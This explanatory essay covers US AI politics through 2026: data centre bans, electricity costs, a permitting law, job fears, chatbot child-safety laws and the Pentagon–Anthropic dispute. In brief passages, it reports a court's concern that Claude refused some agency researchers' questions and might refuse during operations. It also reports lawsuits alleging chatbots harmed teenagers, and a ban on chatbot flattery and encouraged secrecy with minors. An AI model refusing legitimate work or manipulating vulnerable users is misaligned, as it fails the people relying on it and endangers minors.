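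Some other work from the safety summits continued. Many of the companies that had made promises in Seoul published their safety plans, though none presented them on stage in Paris. A week before the summit, Bengio and more than a hundred contributors published the first *International AI Safety Report*, a review of what AI could do and what risks it posed. China responded to calls for a Chinese safety institute by announcing its own body, though it worked differently from the British and American ones. The European Union's AI Act, which had become law in August 2024, remained in force.

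### How well Downs's cycle fits

Attention to AI safety rose and fell in a little over two years, roughly in the order that Downs described.

| Downs's stage | What happened with AI | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Before public concern | Specialists and some legislators work on AI before ChatGPT | Well |
| Alarm and hope of a quick solution | Open letters, Senate hearings, Biden's order, Bletchley | Partly: no disaster caused the alarm |
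| Realising the cost | Companies and officials warn that rules would help China | Partly: the warnings began at the first hearings |
| Declining interest | Safety loses its place at the Paris summit | For safety, but not for AI as a whole |
| Little attention, but some institutions remain | The institutes continue under new names | Well for the institutions |

Downs's fourth stage fits worst. He expected people to turn away from the problem, but the Paris summit was ten times the size of the Bletchley one, and governments were announcing larger AI projects than ever. Leaders had come to see AI more as a prize to win than as a danger to control, the opposite of how the image of nuclear power had changed.

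There is also little sign that voters led the change. In early 2024, *Large bipartisan majorities favor government regulation of AI*, by Kull, Lewitus and Thomas, reported strong support among both parties' voters for seven proposals to regulate AI. This makes it unlikely that politicians dropped regulation because voters had turned against it, though a poll like this doesn't show that people were thinking about AI every day.

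The institutions fit the theory better. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a study of how American government agencies change, found that organisational activity peaked during or just after the peak in public concern. Britain and the United States founded their institutes in the autumn of 2023, when their leaders were highly concerned about AI safety. The institutes outlasted that concern, as Downs would have predicted.

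Downs was also writing about problems that stay much the same while public interest rises and falls, but AI changed quickly throughout this period. CSIS judged that the most advanced models' abilities and risks had grown enormously since Bletchley, even as leaders talked less about the dangers. Whittlestone advised safety advocates to keep proposals ready, since a startling new capability or a serious failure could revive political interest. In April 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview revived that interest in Washington.

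## Data centres, electricity bills and jobs: AI as an economic concern

Many Americans first encountered AI as a political issue when a company wanted to build a data centre near them. A data centre is a large building full of computers that run AI models, store files and support other online services. The largest use as much electricity as a city. During the 2025 campaigns for governor, some candidates began to link data centres to high electricity bills. By December 2026, voters had restricted them in dozens of places, and President Trump had signed a law on who pays for the power data centres use.

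### From the Virginia governor's race to the Ohio ballot

US electricity prices rose 6.9% in 2025, and data centres accounted for roughly 40% of the growth in electricity demand, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. That November, the Democrat Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, after promising to make them "pay their fair share" for electricity. Mikie Sherrill, also a Democrat, won in New Jersey the same day after promising to freeze electricity rates. Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, then added higher taxes on data centres to her promises for 2026.

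These candidates were responding more to anger about prices than to anger about data centres. In *Views of AI and data centers*, Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025) surveyed 1,000 registered voters for Navigator a month after Spanberger's win. A majority had heard little or nothing about new data centres. When asked about one in their own community, 36% supported it, 32% opposed it and 32% were unsure. Voters in both parties were most concerned that it would use too much energy and raise local bills.

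The pollsters also tested two replies to the argument that America should build more data centres to create jobs and keep up with China. The reply that technology companies should pay their fair share did 40 points better than the one calling to "slow or stop" construction. Navigator tests messages for progressive politicians, and neither reply was neutrally worded, but the gap helps explain why Spanberger's phrase spread.

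Opposition was much stronger by August 2026, when 75% of Americans surveyed by the energy news site Heatmap opposed a data centre in their community (reported in The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*, 2026). The two polls used different questions, so they do not measure the change exactly, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 32% to 75%. Local governments had also begun to impose moratoriums, or temporary halts, on new data centres. Ohio alone had 125 local moratoriums by the November elections (Rogelberg, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, 2026).

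On November 3, 2026, communities in about ten states voted directly on data centres. Early counts of the measures ranged from 41 to 45. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cites a later count of 47 from the Ohio Capital Journal, of which 44 had gone against data centres, one had gone in favour and two were still undecided.

Ohio had 21 of these measures, in 18 communities. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes all 21 as restrictions that passed, but four of them were proposals to allow data centres on particular plots of land in the city of Wilmington, and voters rejected them. Eleven were bans of some kind, which won an average of about 73% of the vote, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. The votes across the country ranged from permanent bans to a requirement for public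 hearings:

| Kind of vote | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | Upper Sandusky, Ohio | Passed with nearly 77% |
| Ban above a certain size | Trenton, Ohio: more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average use of 20,000 homes | Passed with 80% |
| Ban for a fixed period | Kansas: ten years, for sites using over 100,000 gallons of water a day | Passed |
| Rezoning to allow data centres | Wilmington, Ohio: four plots | About 80% against each |
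| Public hearings before large industrial projects | Harwood, North Dakota | Failed, the industry's one win |
| Recall of local politicians | Piqua, Ohio: three city commissioners | All three removed |

A vote to restrict data centres was not necessarily a vote against AI. In WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), residents said they feared higher electricity bills, as well as noise, pollution, water use and secretive dealings between companies and officials. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the campaign in Upper Sandusky, said she did not oppose AI but thought the industry had ignored local communities.

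The votes will affect future projects more than current ones. WVXU reports that Ohio has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, and that those with permits will largely go ahead. But in Upper Sandusky, the ban threatens a planned gas power plant, worth nearly $1 billion, that would sell electricity to a data centre next door. The industry's lobbyist for the Midwest said its members now had "a lot of questions" about Ohio. Supporters of data centres point to the economic benefits such places could lose. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce credits the industry with 69,600 jobs in the state in 2025, including construction work.

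Local politicians have a strong reason to take notice. The three Piqua commissioners lost their seats a year after they approved a data centre for Meta. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, has proposed a conditional statewide moratorium, and campaigners are collecting signatures for a 2027 vote on a state constitutional amendment to ban large data centres.

A proposed data centre fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT's release did, because the possible harm is concentrated in a particular community. Residents can respond through a city council or a ballot, whereas they have no comparable say in how an AI company trains its next model. Interest in electricity prices is also less likely to fade in the way Downs described, because a new bill arrives every month.

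### Whether data centres raise household bills

A data centre can push other customers' bills up or down. Much of what a power company spends goes on plants and lines that cost about the same however much electricity people use. A new data centre takes on a share of those costs, which lowers other customers' bills, but the company may also have to build more to supply it, which can raise them.

An invented example shows both effects. A power company spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours at a single price, so each costs 10 cents. A data centre then needs another 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

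| Situation | Yearly cost | Kilowatt-hours sold | Price of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1,000 million | 10 billion | 10.0 cents |
| The grid has spare capacity, and serving the data centre costs $40 million | $1,040 million | 11 billion | 9.5 cents |
| The company must build plants and lines at $200 million a year | $1,200 million | 11 billion | 10.9 cents |
| The company builds them, but the data centre never opens | $1,200 million | 10 billion | 12.0 cents |

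The data centre would pay the electricity company $100 million at the old price. The price falls if the data centre adds less than that to the company's costs and rises if it adds more. The worst outcome for households is paying for equipment that nobody needs.

The consultancy Brattle Group and the Energy Systems Integration Group, a non-profit, modelled how adding one very large customer to the grid would affect everyone else's electricity rates in four US power markets. Across dozens of scenarios, the study, discussed in Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, found that rates fell by about 6% in the best case and rose by about 9% in the worst. Most of the difference came from how much spare capacity the grid had, whether the customer turned up as promised, and how much the rules required it to pay. Regulators control much of this. Because the results come from a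 model rather than actual bills, they show what could happen, not how much Americans have already paid.

Studies of actual costs differ by region and period:

- **Across the states.** Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, found in 2025 that states where electricity demand had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. That fits the second row of the table, but the grid had more room then than it has now.
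- **The Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest.** PJM, the grid operator for Virginia, Ohio and all or part of 11 other states, holds auctions to make sure that it will have enough power plants. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of the auction for 2025–26 to data centres, including ones that companies had not yet built. That was almost two-thirds of the total, and power companies pass much of this cost on to households.
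- **Virginia.** The state legislature's auditors concluded in December 2024 that data centres were paying their share under existing rates. But they estimated that growth in the industry could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

Voters in Ohio and Virginia therefore had good reason to worry about their bills, while voters in a state with plenty of spare power had less. Data centres are only one of several causes of rising bills, and they probably don't account for the whole increase even in PJM's territory. WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026) reports that the national price of a kilowatt-hour rose by 39% in five years, faster than overall inflation. In those years power companies also spent heavily on replacing old equipment and repairing storm damage, and natural gas prices swung widely.

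The industry's critics and defenders can both quote accurate figures, but national averages don't show where data centres have raised costs, and the PJM auction results are a poor guide to bills in the rest of the country.

### How a permitting bill became a law on data centres

The federal government began to act on electricity bills soon after the governors' races. On March 4, 2026, President Trump announced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge with seven large technology companies (The National Law Review, *The Future of Data Center Power*, 2026). In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees power lines between states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for very large customers or propose new ones. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order to PJM, one of the six, failed to settle who would pay for grid upgrades (Howland,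 *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, 2026).

Members of Congress had meanwhile begun to write the pledge's principles into bills, two of which Latitude Media compared. In July, a House committee approved one that would have asked state regulators to consider charging large customers for any power plants, long-distance lines and local wires needed to serve them. Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, proposed the other, which covered only long-distance lines but assigned the task to FERC instead of state regulators.

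Neither became law by itself, but the idea moved forward as part of a much larger bill on permitting, the process by which federal agencies approve pipelines, power lines and other projects. Senators had been negotiating over permitting for years, and growing demand for electricity now made a deal more urgent. On September 30, Heinrich introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act with the Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse and the Republicans Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee. Heinrich said it would make data centres "pay their fair share" of grid upgrades, using the same phrase as Spanberger a year earlier.

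A dispute over wind power had delayed the deal. The administration had suspended five offshore wind projects, and Democrats would not make permits easier to get if Trump could still block the projects they favoured. Trump then offered to ease his restrictions on renewable energy. When the senators introduced the bill, Boston 25 News' *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals* reported that they had put off a vote until after the midterm elections, with control of Congress at stake.

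After the elections the bill moved quickly:

- **November 9:** the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take it up.
- **November 19:** the Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33, with support from 14 Democrats and one independent.
- **December 1:** the House passed it by 249 votes to 176. Forty-six Democrats voted for it and 11 Republicans against.
- **December 3:** Trump signed it.

CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that many Democrats objected to the bill's environmental provisions, and some wanted to wait until January, when the party would control both chambers and could negotiate better terms. Environmental groups and Native American tribes also opposed the bill. Its charges on data centres gave Democratic supporters a provision they could defend. Townhall's *'Huge Legacy Piece for Trump'* (2026) quotes a statement in which the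 leaders of the centrist New Democrat Coalition praised "the toughest restrictions on data centers".

Kingdon's idea of a policy window fits this sequence well. Electricity bills had made the problem familiar, the permitting talks supplied a proposal, and the election gave both parties a reason to show they were acting on prices. AI regulation had none of these advantages in 2023, when Congress could not find time for it.

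### What the law makes data centres pay

Section 2107 of the Act bars power companies from passing the added cost of serving a data centre on to other retail customers. The added cost is what the company would have avoided spending if it had never agreed to serve the site. PJ Media's *Trump Signed the Permitting Law, So Now Who Pays* (2026) gives the example of a transformer. A data centre does not owe the cost of replacing one that was already worn out, but does owe the extra cost of a larger one. Many projects both replace worn-out equipment and add capacity, so regulators will have to divide the cost, and companies will probably dispute how they do it.

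A data centre's owner must still pay these costs after closing the site or leaving early. In the invented example, that would keep households from paying the 12-cent price. States may also charge data centres more than they cost to serve and use the surplus to lower other customers' bills.

The Act also changes what data centres pay for long-distance power lines. FERC's 1994 policy generally let a line's owner charge a new customer either a share of the existing grid's cost or the cost of the additions that customer needed, whichever was higher. Data centres will now pay towards both. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this could raise $55 billion, $35 billion more than under current policy. Their consultancy, Grid Strategies, produced the estimate with funding from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, before FERC had written any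 of the detailed rules.

FERC has until early March 2027 to propose a rule, and must finish it within a year of the proposal. Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* points out that the Act sets no minimum customer size, so FERC has to decide which customers the rule covers. The Act also gives FERC many other tasks, and McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, says the main question is how the commission will prioritise them. The problem of limited attention has therefore moved from Congress to the regulator. Congress has made its decision, but it could be 2028 before data centres pay the new rates for long-distance lines.

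Even full compliance might not lower bills, because the other causes of rising prices would remain. If bills keep going up, voters may conclude that the law failed or that data centres are still not paying.

### Fears about jobs

AI also became an economic concern because of jobs. In September 2026, Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that Gallup had found 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. Workers seem more pessimistic about jobs nationally than about their own, although this comparison relies on polls by different organisations. Earlier in the year, 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce employment overall, according to a figure cited by GZERO Media.

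The labour data are harder to interpret than the polls. The US economy added only 116,000 jobs in 2025, then lost 92,000 in February 2026. Those totals cannot show how much AI contributed, because tariffs, interest rates and immigration policy also affected hiring. Companies that cut entry-level hiring often cited AI, but investors may prefer that explanation to one based on weak sales.

More detailed studies from 2025 suggest that any early effect was concentrated among young workers. Economists at Stanford University examined payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment since late 2022 among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The Budget Lab at Yale University looked at the whole workforce and found no clear disruption in the nearly three years after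 ChatGPT's release. The two findings are compatible, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do much longer tasks, so they may understate AI's current effect on employment.

Politicians may respond to fears about AI and jobs before better data are available. In *AI & Jobs*, an essay from around the summer of 2025, Leicht argued that anxiety about losing jobs usually matters more in politics than the number lost. Leicht expected Democrats to attack AI and the large technology companies over jobs, and Republicans, who had publicly sided with those companies, to emphasise the construction and factory jobs that AI investment creates. Leicht also warned against assuming that fear about jobs would lead to AI regulation, since parties could respond in other ways.

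The proposals in Congress support that warning. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The first would use revenue from the depreciation of AI data centres to fund retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff. The second, with the Republican Mike Rounds, would create a commission to study what Congress should do as AI changes the job market. Both proposals would help workers adapt without limiting which jobs companies automate.

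Neither proposal had become law by the time Trump signed the Affordability and Jobs Act. The "jobs" in its title are mainly jobs building and running energy projects. Government has probably done more about bills than about jobs lost to AI more because bills are easier to act on than because people care more about them. A regulator can calculate what a data centre adds to the cost of a power grid and charge its owner, but no agency can yet say with confidence which workers lost their jobs because of AI, and economists disagree about what would help them. A study commission lets Congress give the problem some attention without settling either question.

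### Electricity rules and the most capable models

Congress passed AI-related legislation in nine weeks because of concern about prices, but the provisions cover power consumption rather than what AI can do. Section 2107 treats a site that trains a frontier model the same as one that mines Bitcoin or hosts office software. It would not require a company to test a model for hacking ability before releasing it, or to report an accident. The senators who wrote the Act lead the committees on energy and the environment, and their staff had little reason to study AI itself.

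Other bills do cover the most capable models. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in June 2026, would require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but Congress had not passed it.

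Restrictions on building could still slow AI, because companies need more computing power to train and run larger models. The local bans are unlikely to do this soon, since they mostly exempt projects that already have permits and a company can often build elsewhere. The Cato Institute notes that Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, but doesn't show that American opposition caused the decision. A ban covering all of Ohio, or several states like it, would be harder to avoid.

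The Affordability and Jobs Act, the main federal response to public anger about data centres, may instead lead to more of them. It makes data centres more expensive to run but shortens environmental reviews and limits lawsuits against energy projects, and Trump has said that it will allow new data centres to be built, according to KSL's *Trump signs Sen. Mike Lee's permitting reform bill into law*. A company competing to release the best model may well accept a higher bill to get electricity a year earlier.

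Some politicians are trying to turn local opposition into limits on AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the November results when he called for a national ban on new data centres. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres, also called for a pause in AI development. Both proposals go well beyond requiring data centres to pay their fair share. When Russell and colleagues compared that demand with slowing construction in 2025, it was far more popular. Ohio voters have since approved bans by large margins, but those bans applied to data centres in their own towns.

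## Child safety, "woke AI" and state laws: AI in cultural and partisan disputes

Long before chatbots became popular, American parents were accusing social media companies of harming children, conservatives were accusing them of political bias, and states wanted to regulate them while Congress hesitated. From 2025, all three disputes extended to AI. The people involved already had organisations, allies and draft bills, so they could act on AI quickly, though they often treated it as a new example of an old problem.

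### Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long attachment to a chatbot from Character.AI, a company whose users create AI characters and talk to them. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. Most people learned of these deaths only when the parents sued, in October 2024 and August 2025. The lawsuits made parts of the boys' conversations public.

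The Raine case seems to have raised interest in regulation more than earlier warnings about catastrophe did. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and the Bletchley summit, then rose with news of teenage suicides in late August 2025. Search volume is volatile and a poor measure of lasting concern, but new lawsuits kept the subject in the news. By September 2026, NPR had counted at least 75 suits against AI developers over harm from chatbots, many involving children (*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, 2026).

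It is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a death. Character.AI settled several suits in January 2026, including the Setzer family's, but a settlement does not establish fault. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death and blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week sent ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, so the figure does not measure how often ChatGPT causes harm.

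### A unanimous committee and competing bills

Parents of both boys testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The next month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to bar companies from offering anyone under 18 companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or emotional support. It did much better than their 2023 proposal to license AI developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on April 30, 2026, with bereaved parents in the room.

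The senators agreed less than the vote suggests. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that before voting, they narrowed the bill to require age checks only for companion chatbots, not AI systems in general. Democrat Alex Padilla voted for it but worried about the security of the identity documents companies would collect. Republican Ted Cruz also voted for it, days after introducing a rival bill that relied on accounts managed by parents.

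In June, Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced another chatbot bill, the SAFE KIDS Act. The House overwhelmingly passed a package of online safety measures on June 29, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate left the package's future unclear. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Nearly everyone in Congress wanted to protect children from chatbots, but members disagreed about whether to ban products, check ages or give parents more control.

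Congress had passed one related law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The act criminalized publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours. It applies to people who publish the images and sites that carry them, but not to companies that build AI models.

### State laws with many exceptions

States moved faster, and twelve had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Most of these laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to a machine, protect minors, have a procedure for users in crisis, and keep chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Three were already in force, and the other nine will take effect in 2027.

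Some state chatbot laws may cover few products. Colorado's exempts 12 categories of product, including chatbots within search engines and tools designed mainly for developers or researchers. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told NPR that the makers of ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini could try to claim an exemption. Sean Camacho, a Democratic sponsor of the law, replied that it targets chatbots that groom children or talk them into self-harm, and that ordinary commercial uses needed protection.

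The industry also helped write these bills. A person familiar with the Colorado bill told NPR that Google had worked on it with a local health charity, and a Republican legislator there described turning down a Google lobbyist seeking a sponsor. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died by suicide in 2023 after using Character.AI's chatbots, had asked legislators to act and expected to be consulted, but the sponsors introduced the bill without her input. In Kingdon's terms, the companies had a proposal ready when the families opened a policy window.

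Later laws were stricter. In September 2026 California required chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they had tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. On October 28 New York banned a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for minors, such as flattery, encouraging secrecy and claiming to have emotions. From January 1, 2027, the state's attorney general can sue companies that break the law. A policy analyst quoted in the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) warned that several of the law's terms are vague, which could make it hard to enforce.

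On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven were Republicans and that 42 attorneys general had joined the comparable action against Meta in 2023. Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026), so the states had reason to think the approach could work against an AI company. OpenAI responded that it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants rules that apply to all companies.

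One of the states' demands goes far beyond child safety. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) reports that they want to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. This is an odd demand for a consumer protection suit, and a state judge may well refuse it. But it shows that some officials who took up AI to protect children have started to ask about the most capable systems.

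### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to keep out. Conservatives had complained about biased chatbots since at least February 2024, when Google's image generator depicted America's founders as people of other races, the kind of error the order cites.

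Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts, and a company that breaks them may have to pay to replace its model. The order does not cover sales to other customers. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that made compliance fairly ordinary paperwork. It mostly asked sellers for documents about their models and a way for users to report bad answers. The order therefore reached implementation, but it concerned the political slant of a model's answers, not its capabilities.

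The same complaint soon appeared in the dispute over state laws. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. In December 2025, Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. He gave Colorado's as an example and argued that it might force models to produce false results.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon over the military's use of its model Claude, under a contract worth up to $200 million. The company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 27 Trump, who called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company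 a supply chain risk, which meant military contractors had to stop using its products too.

Two courts then reached different results:

- **San Francisco, August 27, 2026.** Judge Rita Lin ruled that the label was "illegal and baseless". Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that Anthropic won four of its five claims, including one that the government had punished it for speaking to the press. Lin noted that days before calling the company a danger, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to make it supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.
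- **Washington, September 25, 2026.** An appeals court upheld a separate label by two votes to one. The Pentagon had issued it under another law, which in the majority's view does not require a hostile motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, since it had already refused some researchers' questions at one agency.

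The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work, but the second ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

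The dispute began over whether a company or the government should decide if an AI model may help to kill people or watch citizens without a person in control. The two courts ruled on free speech and government purchasing law without answering that question, while politicians argued about whether Anthropic was loyal. A think tank close to Trump even cited Anthropic's own warnings about the threats from frontier models to support the Pentagon, as Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

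### Attempts to override the states

Preemption is a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. AI companies and their supporters want it because 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow. A technology trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

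In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn represents Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. She first negotiated a shorter ban with exceptions for artists and children, then decided the exceptions were too weak. On July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail.

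Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and gave up in early December. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and the administration was slow to carry this one out. The task force started in January 2026, but by May the Commerce Department had still not produced its overdue list of onerous state laws, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

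On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national AI standard, this time offering concessions. States could still enforce general laws protecting children and consumers, and decide where companies build data centres, but could not regulate AI development, the Los Angeles Times reported in *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Republicans planned to attach preemption to the popular children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

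Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a different compromise in June. For three years, their 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on how developers build AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and pass an independent audit every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The audit requirement would also have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which the pair introduced on July 23, bars new state rules only on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

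After the November elections, Trahan went further and proposed that federal law set only a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him. After a year and a half of trying, supporters of preemption had not passed a statute, and the main House bill was moving away from their position.

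They had more success in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one. The lawsuits were not the only reason, since Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024. Connecticut, by contrast, enacted a broad AI law even though the industry had asked for a veto.

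### Why the opponents could not agree on a law

The groups that helped to defeat preemption had different reasons for doing so.

| Who opposed it | What they wanted to protect | What they want from Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Governors, attorneys general and legislators of both parties | Their power to make and enforce laws | For some, rules on catastrophic risks only |
| Conservatives focused on families, such as the Institute for Family Studies | State action against harm to children | Legal liability for AI companies |
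| Populist Republicans, such as Hawley | Limits on large technology companies | A ban on companion chatbots for minors |
| Privacy groups, such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center | The strongest state protections | A national law that matches them |
| Most Democrats in Congress | Accountability for AI companies | Binding federal rules before states give up power |

These groups only had to vote the same way once to block the ban, but to pass a law they would have to agree on its text. Suppose 45 senators want strong federal rules that let states pass their own laws too, 35 want one light national rule, and 20 want to leave AI to the states. The light rule loses 65 to 35. The strong rules get only 45 votes, and most bills need 60 to overcome a filibuster. Both proposals fail, although 80 senators want some kind of federal law.

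Several opponents also preferred no federal law to a bad compromise, since states could then keep regulating AI. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, who objected even to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI." Others did not oppose national rules. Blackburn has her own broad AI bill and promises in its full title to eliminate "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", which is also the industry's argument for preemption.

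Voters did not force the parties to settle. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 62% wanted states to be free to regulate AI. The institute campaigns against preemption, and prompted questions like these tend to produce high levels of support.

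In an experiment within the survey, each person read about a Democratic or Republican candidate with a randomly chosen position on AI, and said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters favoured candidates who would make companies liable for harm to children. Nationally, they were fairly neutral about candidates who supported preemption, but Republican-leaning voters in Michigan and Louisiana were strongly against them. Republican politicians therefore had a clearer reason to act on chatbots than to take a side on preemption.

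### What moves people: a test of 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tested whether fears about children also move people more than other fears about AI. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

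This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, unlike a prompted rating. Together the respondents made 15,945 pairs of choices and saw each message about 3,500 times. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

A message that 1,200 people picked as most compelling and 500 as least, out of 3,500 showings, would score 0.2.

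Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. The three messages about children scored more evenly than those on any other theme, so the wording mattered less. Existential risk was last or second to last in most groups but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's summary overstates the result when it puts existential risk last in every group.

The scores are relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some themes must score below zero even if all 18 messages would persuade people to act. The test shows only that people found warnings about extinction less compelling than the alternatives, not that the warnings have no effect. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Respondents never had to sign a petition or contact a politician.

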